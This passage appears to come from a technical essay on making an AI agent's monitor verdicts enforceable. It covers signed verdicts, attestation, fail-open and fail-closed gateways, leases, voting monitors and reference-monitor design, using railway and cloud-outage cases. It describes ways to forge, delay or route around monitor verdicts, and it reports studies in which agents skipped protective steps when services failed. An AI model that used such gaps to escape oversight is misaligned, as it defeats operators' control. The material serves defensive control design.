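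How small the result has to be depends on the safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from 1 to 4 for how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously. At SIL 3, the whole function, including sensors, logic, motors and the links between them, must have fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61784-3 recommends that each link use no more than 1% of that budget, as the PROFINET specialist PS-cE explains in *Communication PFH* (2023). For SIL 3, the link's share is 10⁻⁹ per hour. (Srinivasan and colleagues use limits ten times stricter, without explaining the difference.)

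With at most one damaged message an hour, the calculation for OPC UA Safety is

1 × 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ undetected errors per hour

This is 0.4% of the SIL 3 budget, or about one accepted error every 285,000 years. The OPC Foundation's *PFH and PFD values of a logical safety communication link* gives the results for three settings.

| Shortest time allowed between errors | Damaged messages per hour, at most | Undetected errors per hour | Highest level allowed | 1% of that level's budget |
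|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 10 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 600 minutes | 0.1 | 4.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | SIL 4 | 10⁻¹⁰ |

No AI monitor is nearly this reliable at judging actions, so accidental damage in transit should be among the ticket company's smallest worries. But the figures hold only if nobody is deliberately choosing the errors.

### Why a check code does not stop an attacker

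A CRC, like a plain hash, uses no secret, so an attacker can compute a correct code for a forged "allow". That message passes every time, and the 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ figure does not apply to it. PROFIsafe's monitoring number is not sent, but it is derived from the codename, which is configuration data and not a protected key. The OPC Foundation states that its safety specification sets no security requirements and assumes that the underlying communication system provides adequate protection. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, which publishes PROFIsafe, relies on separate security measures, such as dividing the network into zones.

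NEN sorts networks into three categories. A Category 1 network is closed, with a fixed, known set of devices and a negligible risk of unauthorised access. A Category 2 network is open or changeable, but the risk is still negligible. In Category 3 the risk is not negligible, and the standard requires cryptography. The ticket company's network belongs in Category 3 even if no outsider can reach it, because the monitored agent is connected to it.

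iTeh Standards' *EN 50159:2026* (2026), which lists July 2026 as the publication date, describes a revision of the standard that keeps the three categories and refers readers to separate railway cybersecurity standards for protection against attackers. Separate documents therefore cover accidents and attacks, and separate departments often handle them. A company that copies only the safety standard will have check codes that catch accidental errors well, but it will have no defence against forgery.

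A MAC closes this gap. Suppose an attacker without the key sends forged verdicts to the gateway and can see whether it accepts each one. If the tag has *t* bits and looks random to anyone without the key, a single guess succeeds with probability 1 in 2ᵗ. The chance that at least one of *q* guesses succeeds cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most about

*q* / 2ᵗ

At 1,000 attempts a second, this bound reaches one half after 25 days for a 32-bit tag, so a tag long enough to catch accidental errors can be too short to stop a patient attacker. With a 128-bit tag, the chance of a successful forgery is about 1 in 10²⁶ after a century of attempts at the same rate.

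Limiting the number of attempts also helps. If the gateway stops and calls an administrator after ten bad tags, the chance that it accepts a forged 32-bit tag is at most 10 in 2³², about 2 in a billion. But then anyone who can send ten bad messages can halt the agent, so a longer tag is better wherever there is room for it.

The bound assumes a sound algorithm and a secret key. It covers only messages that the key holder never tagged, so it does not cover replays or misuse by someone who holds the key. NEN likewise says that its standard as a whole gives no protection against misuse by authorised sources.

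### Two railways that accepted any well-formed command

On 29 August 2023, unauthorised radio signals stopped 25 trains in four regions of Poland, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*. The signal, called radio-stop, lets railway staff halt trains in an emergency. The older analogue radios could not check who had sent it.

Ireneusz Merchel, then head of the track operator PKP PLK, promised to speed up the change from analogue to digital radios. Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi* puts the total cost at about 200 million złoty, mostly paid by the train companies. According to Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*, PKP PLK expected to need another year, and the train companies still had to replace 42% of their devices.

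The full repair has taken longer. In January 2025, deputy infrastructure minister Malepszak (2025) wrote that new radios would make it possible to encode the signal, which should rule out unauthorised use. The radios are part of a project to install GSM-R, a digital radio system for railways, on about 13,800 kilometres of line. PKP PLK and its contractor were in mediation over the schedule, and Malepszak could not give a completion date. Telecompaper's *PKP completes GSM-R tests on new high-speed train line* reports that PKP PLK has finished testing the system on the Central Rail Line at 250 km/h.

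The danger of a false stop depends on where the train stops. Merchel said that a false stop delays trains by a few minutes but endangers nobody, because the dispatcher contacts the driver at once and clears the train to continue. In a later case, however, Poland's internal security agency, ABW (2025), said that a man had created a risk of a major disaster by using radio-stop for more than a year to halt trains on bridges in Wrocław. ABW arrested the 57-year-old there on 3 April 2025.

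In the American case, a device on the last wagon of a freight train exchanges radio messages with a unit in the locomotive. The device, which replaced the crewed caboose, reports the train's condition and can apply the rear brakes on command (SecurityWeek, 2025). In July 2025 the US cybersecurity agency published a weakness in this radio link, CVE-2025-1727.

CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) attributes the weakness to the protocol's reliance on a BCH checksum, an error-detecting code related to the CRC. The checksum lets the device at the rear of the train detect commands damaged by interference, but not commands that the locomotive didn't send. A forged command could stop the train suddenly or cause the brakes to fail. The weakness affects every version of the protocol, and CISA names products from Wabtec, Siemens and DPS Electronics. The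 agency knows of no attacks that have used it and says nobody can exploit it remotely.

CISA's advisory offers no patch for the protocol. The Association of American Railroads is pursuing new equipment and protocols to replace the old devices, but CISA gives no date. *CISA Issues CVE for Freight Train Braking Flaw*, on Particle.news, mentions 2027, which no official document confirms. To authenticate commands, both ends of every link need keys and a protocol that uses them, and Poland's experience suggests how long it takes to add these once thousands of devices are in service. The ticket company has only one monitor and one gateway, and can add tags before the agent starts work.

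In both cases the dangerous message was an order to stop or brake. It makes sense to make such orders easy to send, because an emergency stop that needs a key will fail when the key is missing. The ticket company's gateway could refuse to run any statement on an "allow" without a valid tag. If it received a "block" with a missing or invalid tag, it would hold the statement and ask the monitor for a proper verdict, much as the Polish dispatcher calls the driver. An attacker could then delay statements but not cause deletions. The company would still have to check that pausing is harmless at every point, because an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records can leave them in a worse state than before it started.

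### Keys, and what they say about the monitor

A valid signature shows which key signed the verdict. To identify the monitor that produced it, the gateway needs a list that links each key to one monitor, and the company has to keep that list accurate. A key no longer identifies one monitor if a test monitor and the live one share it, or if a backup copies it to another machine. A key that the manufacturer builds into every unit is hardly better than no key. The draft standard *prEN 50159:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025) puts a MAC with a fixed key in the same class as check codes without a key.

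NEN expects a railway to justify how it creates, stores, distributes and revokes its keys, and how often it replaces them. A common way to store a signing key is in a hardware security module, a separate device that produces signatures without releasing the key. This prevents copying, but a program that has taken over the monitor could still use the module to sign "allow", so the company also has to restrict which program may use it.

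A verdict can also depend on which version of the monitor issued it. If a language model does the judging, a change to the model, its instructions, the surrounding program, the company's rules or the score above which the monitor blocks an action creates a new version. The company could issue a new key with every release and remove the old one from the gateway's list, so that the gateway refuses verdicts from withdrawn versions. This works as long as nobody gives the new key to the old version.

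### A common format for the question and the answer

The gateway and the monitor also have to agree on a message format. The AuthZEN working group of the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity, has defined one for exchanges between enforcement points and decision points from different suppliers. A request names a subject (here the agent), an action (run SQL) and a resource (the production database). It can also include a context for anything else, such as the hash of the statement and the gateway's random number. The reply contains a true or false decision and may include its own context.

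A common format removes some of the custom translation code that can drop a limit such as "up to 212 rows". The limit can still get lost if the monitor puts it in the context and the gateway reads only the decision. It is safer to send "true" only when the action may go ahead exactly as described, and "false" otherwise, with the reason or the required approval in the context. A gateway that ignores the context will then refuse too much rather than too little.

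AuthZEN messages normally travel over HTTPS, which encrypts the connection and lets the gateway check the server's identity. This protection ends where the connection ends. In many companies that is at a load balancer, a machine that spreads requests over several servers, and the reply travels unencrypted between the monitor and the load balancer or waits in a queue. The standard reply has no required field for a signature, an expiry time or the monitor's version. The company can put a signed verdict in the reply's context, but it has to define the contents itself and make the monitor and the gateway use the same definition.

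### Proof of which program is running

A company's administrators could install a different monitor and give it the right key. Remote attestation is a way for a machine to prove to another machine which software it has started. The IETF describes the general design in RFC 9334, which has three main roles. The attester is the machine that has to prove something, here the one that runs the monitor. The verifier checks the proof. The relying party, here the gateway, uses the result. (The verifier in this scheme judges software, not the agent's actions.)

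The proof starts as the machine loads the monitor, when a protected part of the processor or a separate security chip calculates a hash of the program, called a measurement. It signs the measurement with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The verifier checks the signature on this evidence and compares the measurement with a list of approved versions. RFC 9334 describes two ways for the result to reach the gateway. In the passport model, the monitor gets the result from the verifier and presents it to the gateway. In the background-check model, the gateway sends the monitor's evidence to the verifier and gets the result back. An attacker could replay old evidence just as they could an old verdict, so the gateway or the verifier can supply a random number for the machine to include in the evidence.

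Attesting before every verdict would be slow, so the monitor attests once each time it starts. It creates a new signing key inside the protected memory and puts a hash of the public key in the evidence. This links the key to a program with an approved measurement, so the gateway can check later verdicts by their signatures alone until the monitor restarts and creates another key. A different program cannot use the old key, because the key never leaves the protected memory.

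AI developers have begun to apply this to guardrails, which are filters that check what a model receives or produces. In proof-of-guardrail, a 2026 design, a developer runs an agent together with a published guardrail inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that the operating system and its administrators cannot read. The user receives the agent's answer with signed evidence that this guardrail ran, while the rest of the agent stays private. The designers warn that a dishonest developer could still build an agent that deceives the guardrail, so a user could receive an unsafe answer with genuine evidence.

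The ticket company would face the same limit. Attestation can show that version 4.2 of the monitor produced the "allow", but not that the monitor judged well, that it received a true description of the statement, or that the gateway enforced the verdict. A measurement taken at startup also misses an attacker who later takes over the monitor through a programming error. If the monitor sends its questions to a language model on another company's servers, the measurement covers only the monitor's own program, so the model could change without altering the measurement.

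In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the hardware itself that recovered attestation keys from current Intel and AMD servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. An unprotected machine with a stolen key can produce evidence that looks genuine. The attack requires physical access to the server, and both manufacturers exclude such attacks from what their products promise to prevent, so companies cannot rely on a software update to fix it. They can instead lock server rooms, have the verifier accept only machines they have listed, and revoke keys that may have leaked. An attested monitor in a guarded data centre gives reasonable protection against administrators who work over the network, but much less against anyone who can open the server.

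## What happens when the verdict is late or does not arrive

Signatures, random numbers and attestation help a gateway reject a bad verdict, but they don't help when the verdict is missing. Suppose the agent asks to delete the 212 test accounts just after the monitor's server has crashed. The gateway now holds a request that will get no verdict. The company has to decide beforehand how long the gateway should wait and what it should do when the time is up.

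### Failing open and failing closed

A gateway fails open if it runs the statement without a valid verdict, and fails closed if it refuses. Similarly, an electric lock on a fire exit should fail open in a power cut so that people can get out, but a lock on a vault should stay locked.

If the gateway fails open, an attacker can defeat a "block" by keeping it from arriving, without having to forge an "allow". A full queue or a broken cable can have the same effect by accident. If the gateway fails closed, a missing verdict can delay the deletion but cannot cause it.

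Where no gateway enforces the rule, the agent decides what to do after a check fails. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving seven language models tasks with a built-in protection, such as backing up a file before changing it or scanning a report before uploading it, and making some of the services fail. The agent carried on without the protection in 41 of 249 runs (16%) when they aimed the fault at the protective service, and in 9 of 247 runs (4%) when the faults were random. In 39 of these 50 unprotected runs, the agent still finished its task, so a user who looked only at the result would not have noticed that the protection was missing.

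The same researchers then placed a check at the point where each action takes effect, so that the agent could not avoid it by switching tools. No action went ahead without its protection in 576 runs with this check, compared with 97 violations in 288 runs without it. The agent could still finish a task after an action was refused. With the model DeepSeek Flash, helping the agent find another protected route raised the share of tasks completed safely by 22 percentage points over blocking alone.

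A gateway set to fail closed can still let actions through if another program reports a failed check to it as an approval. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) describes this defect in an optional policy check in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The check asks a language model whether a tool call complies with a policy, and returns "allow" if the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails. Two later safeguards would refuse the call if they received an error, but they receive only an ordinary "allow". To fix this, the check has to report "no verdict" as a separate result and leave the decision to the gateway.

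*Governed MCP* (2026) proposes a design for controlling agents' tools from inside the operating system. Its gate denies a call when the model that judges calls is unavailable. This rule does not cover cases where the model returns a well-formed but wrong answer, so the design relies on other checks for those.

### How long to wait

A timeout is the longest the gateway will wait for a verdict. In Shaw's fault tests, 3.6% of decisions missed a two-second timeout. A gateway that fails closed would refuse those actions, including the harmless ones, and a gateway that fails open would run them, including the harmful ones. A longer timeout reduces the number of missed verdicts but holds up more work. Before choosing a timeout, the company should measure how long the monitor takes on its slowest ordinary requests.

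An agent can delay a verdict by writing a long request, because a language model takes longer to judge one. If the gateway fails open, a long enough request could go through unjudged, so the gateway should refuse requests above a fixed size. The gate in *Governed MCP* handles waiting requests in order of arrival, so one busy agent can also delay verdicts for the others. A separate queue or quota for each agent limits this delay.

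When the timeout passes, the gateway should close the request so that a later "allow" has no effect. Otherwise, an agent that retries a refund could pay the customer twice.

A timeout or cancel function in the agent's own software gives weaker protection. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In several of them, an action could take effect after the framework had reported a timeout or cancellation, because the tool kept running in the background. Five of the frameworks can pause an action until it is approved, but in all five, another action in the same step could go ahead during the pause.

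Khan's basic tests used small programs without a language model, so they show that the gaps exist but not how often they matter. When live models ran the frameworks, actions got past the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. But in more realistic tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the gap did not appear. Khan also built a gate outside the frameworks. As long as every action passed through it, the gate blocked every kind of violation in the tests, and it added about a millisecond to each change.

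### How many actions finish before a stop

If the gateway runs actions at once and the monitor judges them afterwards, the agent keeps working until a stop takes effect. Suppose the agent performs *r* actions a second. After the first harmful action, the monitor needs *t*₁ seconds to judge it, the verdict needs *t*₂ seconds to reach the gateway, and the gateway needs *t*₃ seconds to stop the agent. In that time the agent completes about

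*N* = *r* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃)

further actions. Say the ticket company's agent is issuing two refunds a second after a cancelled concert and starts paying the wrong people.

| Arrangement | Judging | Delivery | Stopping | Further refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic monitor reads each refund at once | 6 s | 1 s | 3 s | 20 |
| The gateway remembers each permission for 30 seconds | 6 s | 1 s | up to 30 s | up to 74 |
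| The monitor reads the log once a minute | up to 66 s | 1 s | 3 s | up to 140 |
| A person has to confirm the alert and takes five minutes | 306 s | 1 s | 3 s | 620 |

In the last row, 600 of the 620 refunds happen during the wait for the person, so a faster network would barely help. Running more agents increases every figure. Fifty copies of the agent with the same fault would make 1,000 wrong refunds in the ten seconds of the first row.

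The company can also use the formula in reverse. If it can tolerate five wrong refunds and a stop takes ten seconds, the gateway should allow no more than one refund every two seconds. Enforcing that rate also protects against bursts, which an average rate hides. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that halts model output across OpenAI's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also cuts off output if the system goes down.

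### Heartbeats and leases

The formula assumes that the order to stop arrives. If the connection between the monitor and the gateway is down, the agent could keep issuing refunds for hours. To detect such a failure, the monitor can send heartbeats, which are short messages sent at fixed intervals to show that it is working. If several in a row fail to arrive, the gateway treats the monitor as unavailable. Each heartbeat needs a fresh number and a MAC, or someone could replay old ones to hide that the monitor has stopped.

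Heartbeats matter most for monitors that only send alerts, because a lack of alerts can mean either that the monitor has failed or that it has found nothing to report. Google Cloud reported such a failure in Google SecOps, its security monitoring service. From 22 April 2025, a configuration error kept the service from running certain real-time detection rules, for three days in its main US and European regions and for up to 15 days elsewhere. Google posted the first notice on 12 May, five days after fixing the error, and then reran the rules on the missed data. A heartbeat showing only that a server was running would probably not have revealed the problem. A better heartbeat would include the number of the last action the monitor judged, or its verdict on a test request with a known answer.

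A heartbeat still depends on somebody reacting when it stops. A lease, which is a permission that expires unless someone renews it, makes the reaction automatic. The monitor might give the agent a 30-second lease to issue refunds and renew it every 10 seconds. To stop the agent, the monitor sends a "block" and stops renewing the lease, so the permission expires even if the "block" is lost.

The longest the agent can run after losing contact follows from the worst possible timing. Suppose the monitor renews the lease at 14:00:00 and the connection fails a moment later. The lease has its full length *L* left. If the gateway's clock is behind by *e*, the gateway recognises the expiry that much too late. An action that starts in the last instant then takes up to *w* to finish. The agent's last effect therefore comes no later than

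*T* = *L* + *e* + *w*

after the loss of contact. With a 30-second lease, half a second of clock error and database statements that take up to 12 seconds, *T* is 42.5 seconds. At two refunds a second, the agent could start 61 refunds in the first 30.5 seconds.

The gateway can nearly eliminate the clock error by measuring the lease on its own clock from the moment it asks for a renewal, much as the receiver does in OPC UA Safety. Only the speed of that clock then matters, and running 0.01% slow adds 3 milliseconds to a 30-second lease. The work in progress is harder to limit. In the frameworks Khan tested, some background tools kept running after a cancellation, so *w* had no reliable upper limit. The ticket company can set a 12-second limit in the database, which then cancels any statement that runs longer and undoes its partial changes.

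Shorter leases stop a runaway agent sooner but cause more false stops. Suppose the network loses 1% of renewals, each independently of the others. With a 30-second lease and a renewal every 10 seconds, two losses in a row are enough to stop the agent, because the third renewal arrives just as the lease expires. There are 8,640 renewals a day, so this happens

8,640 × 0.01² ≈ 0.86 times a day

A 40-second lease expires only after three messages in a row are lost, which happens about once every four months. Compared with a 30-second lease, it would allow ten more seconds of possible unsupervised work but avoid an almost daily interruption. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so the true improvement would be smaller.

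The monitor can also make renewal depend on how far behind it is. If it renews only when it has judged everything up to ten seconds ago, an overloaded monitor will stop the agent instead of falling further behind.

### A block on OpenAI's service

OpenAI's developer documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews agents' reasoning and actions while they work. The service looks for signs that an agent has misunderstood its instructions in situations with serious consequences, such as deleting data, and can stop the conversation. The amount of protection depends on how the developer's software calls the model.

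| Type of request | Monitored? | What can follow a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with persisted reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI's compaction | Yes | OpenAI can block the rest of the conversation. |
| Responses API, with none of these | Yes | The developer can receive an alert, but OpenAI does not stop the conversation automatically. |
| Chat Completions API | Not by this system | Only OpenAI's other safety checks apply. |

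The Responses API and the Chat Completions API are two interfaces for sending requests to OpenAI's models. The mechanisms in the first row carry a conversation's context from one request to the next by keeping the model's earlier reasoning, holding a connection open or condensing a long history. They let OpenAI recognise that a new request continues a flagged conversation. Two agents with the same model and instructions can therefore have different protection because of a technical choice their developers made for other reasons. Setting up alerts does not turn on automatic stopping.

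The review runs alongside the agent's work, so an action may be complete before the service flags it. OpenAI warns that a stop does not undo earlier actions and recommends that developers keep their own safeguards, including human approval for actions with serious consequences.

After a block, further requests in the conversation return an error. The developer's software must then stop sending out actions and must not retry automatically, and a person should compare what the agent did with what the user wanted. There is no general way to resume a stopped conversation, so a false alarm can prevent the agent from finishing its work.

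If the "request_paused" field in the alert record is "true", OpenAI has registered a block, but this does not confirm that execution has stopped. Tools can run in the developer's own software, where the block cannot reach them. If the model has already ordered ten refunds and that software has queued them, they may still go out. OpenAI tells developers to check the state of the task and the tools' records. In the ticket company's own system, the gateway could send the monitor separate confirmations that it has received the stop, that it is refusing new actions, and that nothing is still running. An administrator should not assume that the agent has stopped until the third confirmation arrives.

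### Outages that began in a check

If the system fails closed, no action can proceed without the monitor's verdict, so a fault in the monitor stops all work. In 2025, two large internet companies had outages that began this way.

Google's Service Control program checks each request to its cloud services for authorisation, policy and quotas, which limit how much a customer may use. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's incident report on the outage of 12 June 2025. A policy change with blank fields spread to every region within seconds. Recently added code for checking quotas could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed repeatedly around the world. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40. Recovery in one large region still took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, because the restarting copies of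 Service Control all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. The outage also disabled Google's status page, which delayed the first public notice by about an hour.

Google promised to separate the checks and make them fail open, to spread policy data gradually, to keep new code switched off by default and to add random delays between retries. Its report does not distinguish between quota checks and authorisation checks, though Service Control does both. Failing open makes sense for quotas, because the worst result is that some customers use more than their share, but for authorisation it could give strangers access to customers' data.

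Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that its bot detector reads. When the file exceeded a fixed limit, the program that handles traffic crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw errors from about 11:20 UTC. Most core traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services were working normally by 17:06.

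An older version of the same program stayed up but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who had set their sites to block bots also blocked real visitors. As in Gemini CLI, a program had turned a failure into an ordinary-looking result, but here the result led to blocking. Cloudflare's login service for companies' internal applications failed closed, which was disruptive but is how a login check should fail. Most users saw an error page, and nobody whose login failed reached the application behind it.

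The second outage began on 5 December, when Cloudflare's engineers used an emergency off switch to disable an internal testing tool (Cloudflare, 2025). They had never used the switch on that type of rule, and doing so triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. For about 25 minutes, sites that account for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) supports off switches but points out that every reliability feature adds complexity and can create new failures; this applies to timeouts and leases as well.

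In both cases, Cloudflare's security systems kept its staff from tools they needed for the repair, according to the company's *Code Orange* (2025). In 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had built backup authorisation routes for 18 key services and now releases most configuration changes gradually, reversing them automatically if something breaks. If a program cannot read a new configuration, it keeps using the last good one where possible. Otherwise it fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Cloudflare chose to have the bot detector fail open, which lets traffic through.

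The ticket company's monitor can likewise fall back on its last good set of rules, preferably with a limit on their age. The gateway cannot reuse the last good verdict, because accepting an old "allow" for a new request is the replay that the signed number prevents.

### Different defaults for different actions

A company can choose a default for each kind of action by comparing costs. Let *p* be the chance that an unjudged action is harmful, *H* the harm it would do, and *D* the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing is cheaper when

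*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and a wrongful refusal costs €1. A large refund with a possible loss of €50,000 has an expected harm of €5, so the gateway should refuse it. Looking up a single order, with a possible loss of €200, has an expected harm of €0.02, so the gateway should allow it.

This calculation fails if somebody held back the verdicts in order to act without them. If one in ten lookups is then harmful, the expected harm of each rises to €20. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, faults aimed at the protection likewise did far more damage than random ones. A cap on unjudged actions limits the loss even if *p* is unknown. If the gateway allows 50 lookups without a verdict and then refuses, the company can lose at most 50 × €200, or €10,000.

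| Action | Default when no verdict arrives |
|---|---|
| Read public event details | Allow, and have the monitor judge the request later. |
| Look up a customer's order | Allow up to 50 times, then refuse. |
| Edit an event description | Allow if the old version is easy to restore. |
| Delete accounts or pay refunds | Refuse. |
| Halt a running job | Allow under a separate, narrow rule. |

The last row is there because a gateway that refuses everything may also refuse the action that would limit the damage. In *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by a language model, the gate refuses ordinary actions when a signature is invalid or a check fails, but an operator can approve a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, moving to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) also presents a robot control system that fails closed,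 and acknowledges that halting everything can cause failures when timing is critical.

A system can also continue in a degraded mode, with fewer abilities or tighter limits. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) describes such a mode for a mobile phone network where a language model proposes plans and simpler software carries them out. If the model does not respond, the simpler software keeps following the last plan that passed its checks. If the simulation used to test plans no longer matches real traffic, the system makes smaller changes under stricter limits. Continuing with an old plan works here because a phone network needs to keep running and the plan is usually still reasonable. The equivalent for the ticket company would be to let the agent prepare refunds but not issue them until the monitor is working again.

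When the monitor comes back, the waiting requests should not all reach it at once. At Google, restarting programs overloaded a database, and at Cloudflare, a backlog of login attempts slowed the recovery of the customer dashboard. The gateway can discard expired requests and release the rest gradually, with the most urgent first.

### Several monitors and voting rules

A second or third monitor reduces the time without verdicts. A company with one monitor that is unavailable 1% of the time has no verdicts for about 88 hours a year. If it has three such monitors and they fail independently, at least two are working for all but about 2.6 hours a year.

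The company also has to decide how to combine their verdicts. A missed stop is a harmful action that goes ahead, and a false stop is a harmless action that the gateway refuses. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. If two of three monitors must vote "block" to stop an action, the rule goes wrong when at least two of them make the same error. For an error rate *x*, the chance of this is

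3*x*²(1 − *x*) + *x*³ = 3*x*² − 2*x*³

| Rule | Missed stops | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 2% |
| Two monitors, either can stop the action | 1% | 4% |
| Two monitors, both must vote to stop it | 19% | 0.04% |
| Three monitors, two must vote to stop it | 2.8% | 0.12% |

Two out of three is the only multi-monitor rule in this table that improves on a single monitor in both columns. Letting either of two monitors stop an action misses less but doubles the false stops, a tradeoff that may be worthwhile for deletions.

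If one of the three monitors goes silent and the gateway counts silence as "allow", both remaining monitors have to vote "block" to stop an action, and missed stops rise from 2.8% to 19%. If two go silent, the third can no longer stop anything. If the gateway instead counts silence as "block", one "block" vote from the remaining two is enough, so missed stops fall to 1% and false stops rise to 4%. If a second monitor also goes silent, all work halts. A voting system can therefore still fail open, and whether to count silence as "allow" or "block" again depends on the action.

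The weakest assumption is that the monitors' misses are independent, since three copies of the same language model are likely to overlook many of the same things. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, and half of those misses are actions that all three miss. Two-out-of-three voting then misses about 5.8% of harmful actions, about twice the figure in the table, and adding more copies cannot bring the rate below 5%.

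Monitors can also fail at the same time. Google ran separate copies of Service Control in each region, but they all read the same blank fields within seconds and crashed. The ticket company should run its monitors on different models and servers where it can. It should update them one at a time, checking that each still returns verdicts before changing the next. Each monitor should sign its own verdict and the gateway should count the votes, because a separate program that reports only the total could override all three.

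## The point that carries out the verdict

However many monitors vote, one component has to allow or block the action. For the ticket company this is the gateway, and the safeguards described so far assume that the agent has no other route to the database and cannot change the gateway. Security engineers examined both assumptions long before there were AI agents, when the untrusted party was a person writing programs on a shared computer.

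### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A user with a valid account could write a program that took control of the machine, so keeping outsiders away was not enough. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) and a panel of experts recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Despite its name, a reference monitor corresponds to the enforcement point and its rules, not to a monitor that judges an agent's behaviour.

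A working reference monitor has to meet three requirements.

1. The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
2. Nobody may be able to tamper with it, since its answers are worthless once someone has changed it.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

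Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read a file or use a device, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, which mostly ran with that confinement switched off. The supervisor was far too big to serve as the check, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including its supporting software. Testers had also broken into it several times, so it did not protect itself.

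The ticket company could repeat the Honeywell mistake. Suppose its agent is allowed to start a maintenance job that connects to the database with its own password. The gateway checks the request to start the job but none of the job's deletions. The company has to send the job's database statements through the gateway too, or examine the job as carefully as it examines the gateway.

A monitor that uses a large language model cannot meet the third requirement, because nobody can test such a model completely. The enforcement point can meet it, because the gateway only has to check a signature, compare two hashes, read a clock and look up a number. A short program can do this without evaluating the deletion itself. Separating the monitor from the gateway confines the untestable part to the judgement, though the gateway will still pass a wrong "allow" from the monitor.

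What the agent may ask for also affects how much the gateway has to check. Anderson thought that even the computers of 1972 could support a fairly secure query system if users could only send queries and not write programs, although there was still some risk that a developer had hidden a way around the controls. An agent with a "run SQL" tool is close to a user who can write programs. If the company replaces that tool with one that accepts only a list of account numbers to delete, the gateway has far less to check.

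### Complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists complete mediation as one of eight design principles and applies it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. A gateway that accepts connections for the first few seconds after a restart, before it has loaded its rules, breaks the principle even if it checks every later call.

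They were also sceptical of remembering the result of an earlier check to save time. If somebody withdraws a permission, the system has to update every remembered copy. In the refund example, the gateway that remembered each permission for 30 seconds allowed up to 74 further refunds because its copy was out of date.

Another of their principles is to list what a program may do instead of what it may not. Suppose the company forbids the DELETE command but forgets TRUNCATE, which empties a whole table. Nobody notices the mistake until an agent uses TRUNCATE. If the company instead lists the permitted commands and forgets one, the gateway refuses it and somebody soon complains. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted protection mechanisms small enough to inspect line by line, because normal users don't look for unintended ways in and so rarely find them.

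Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, found that security checks were less concentrated in ZeroClaw, an open-source framework for building agents. Security-related code appeared in 104 of its 200 source files, though Yu searched for terms such as "deny" and "auth", so some of those files may only mention a check. Yu also found stronger evidence that the checks were scattered. ZeroClaw had three different ways of checking that a file path stayed inside the agent's workspace, so fixing one might leave the others unfixed. It had a module for human approvals, but 16 of the 17 files that dealt with approvals were outside it. As the framework grew from 91 files to 200, the share containing security code stayed between 42% and 52%.

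Yu recommends writing each check once and attaching it to functions with a one-line label. In a small reconstruction, eight labels replaced about 195 lines of rate-limiting code, not counting the shared check itself. This would remove the inconsistencies, but a developer who forgot to label a new tool would still leave it unchecked. That cannot happen if every call has to take the same route.

### What watching and halting can enforce

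Even a perfect reference monitor cannot enforce every rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program's steps and halting the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a mechanism has information about the steps so far and the next step, but not about what the program will do later or might have done instead.

A run σ is a sequence of steps, and OK(σ) means that σ obeys the rule. A rule must meet three conditions for the mechanism to enforce it.

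- It judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- If OK(τ) is false for a run τ so far, then OK(τσ) is false for every continuation σ. Nothing the program does later can repair a violation.
- If OK(σ) is false, then OK is already false for the first *i* steps of σ, for some finite *i*. Every violation shows at a definite moment.

Rules of this kind are called safety properties, which informally means they require that some bad thing never happens. One of Schneider's examples is "Send no message after reading a file". To apply it, the enforcement point needs to record only whether a file has been read.

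| What has happened so far | The agent reads a file | The agent sends a message | The agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has read no file. | Allow, and move to the next row | Allow | Allow |
| It has read a file. | Allow | Halt | Allow |

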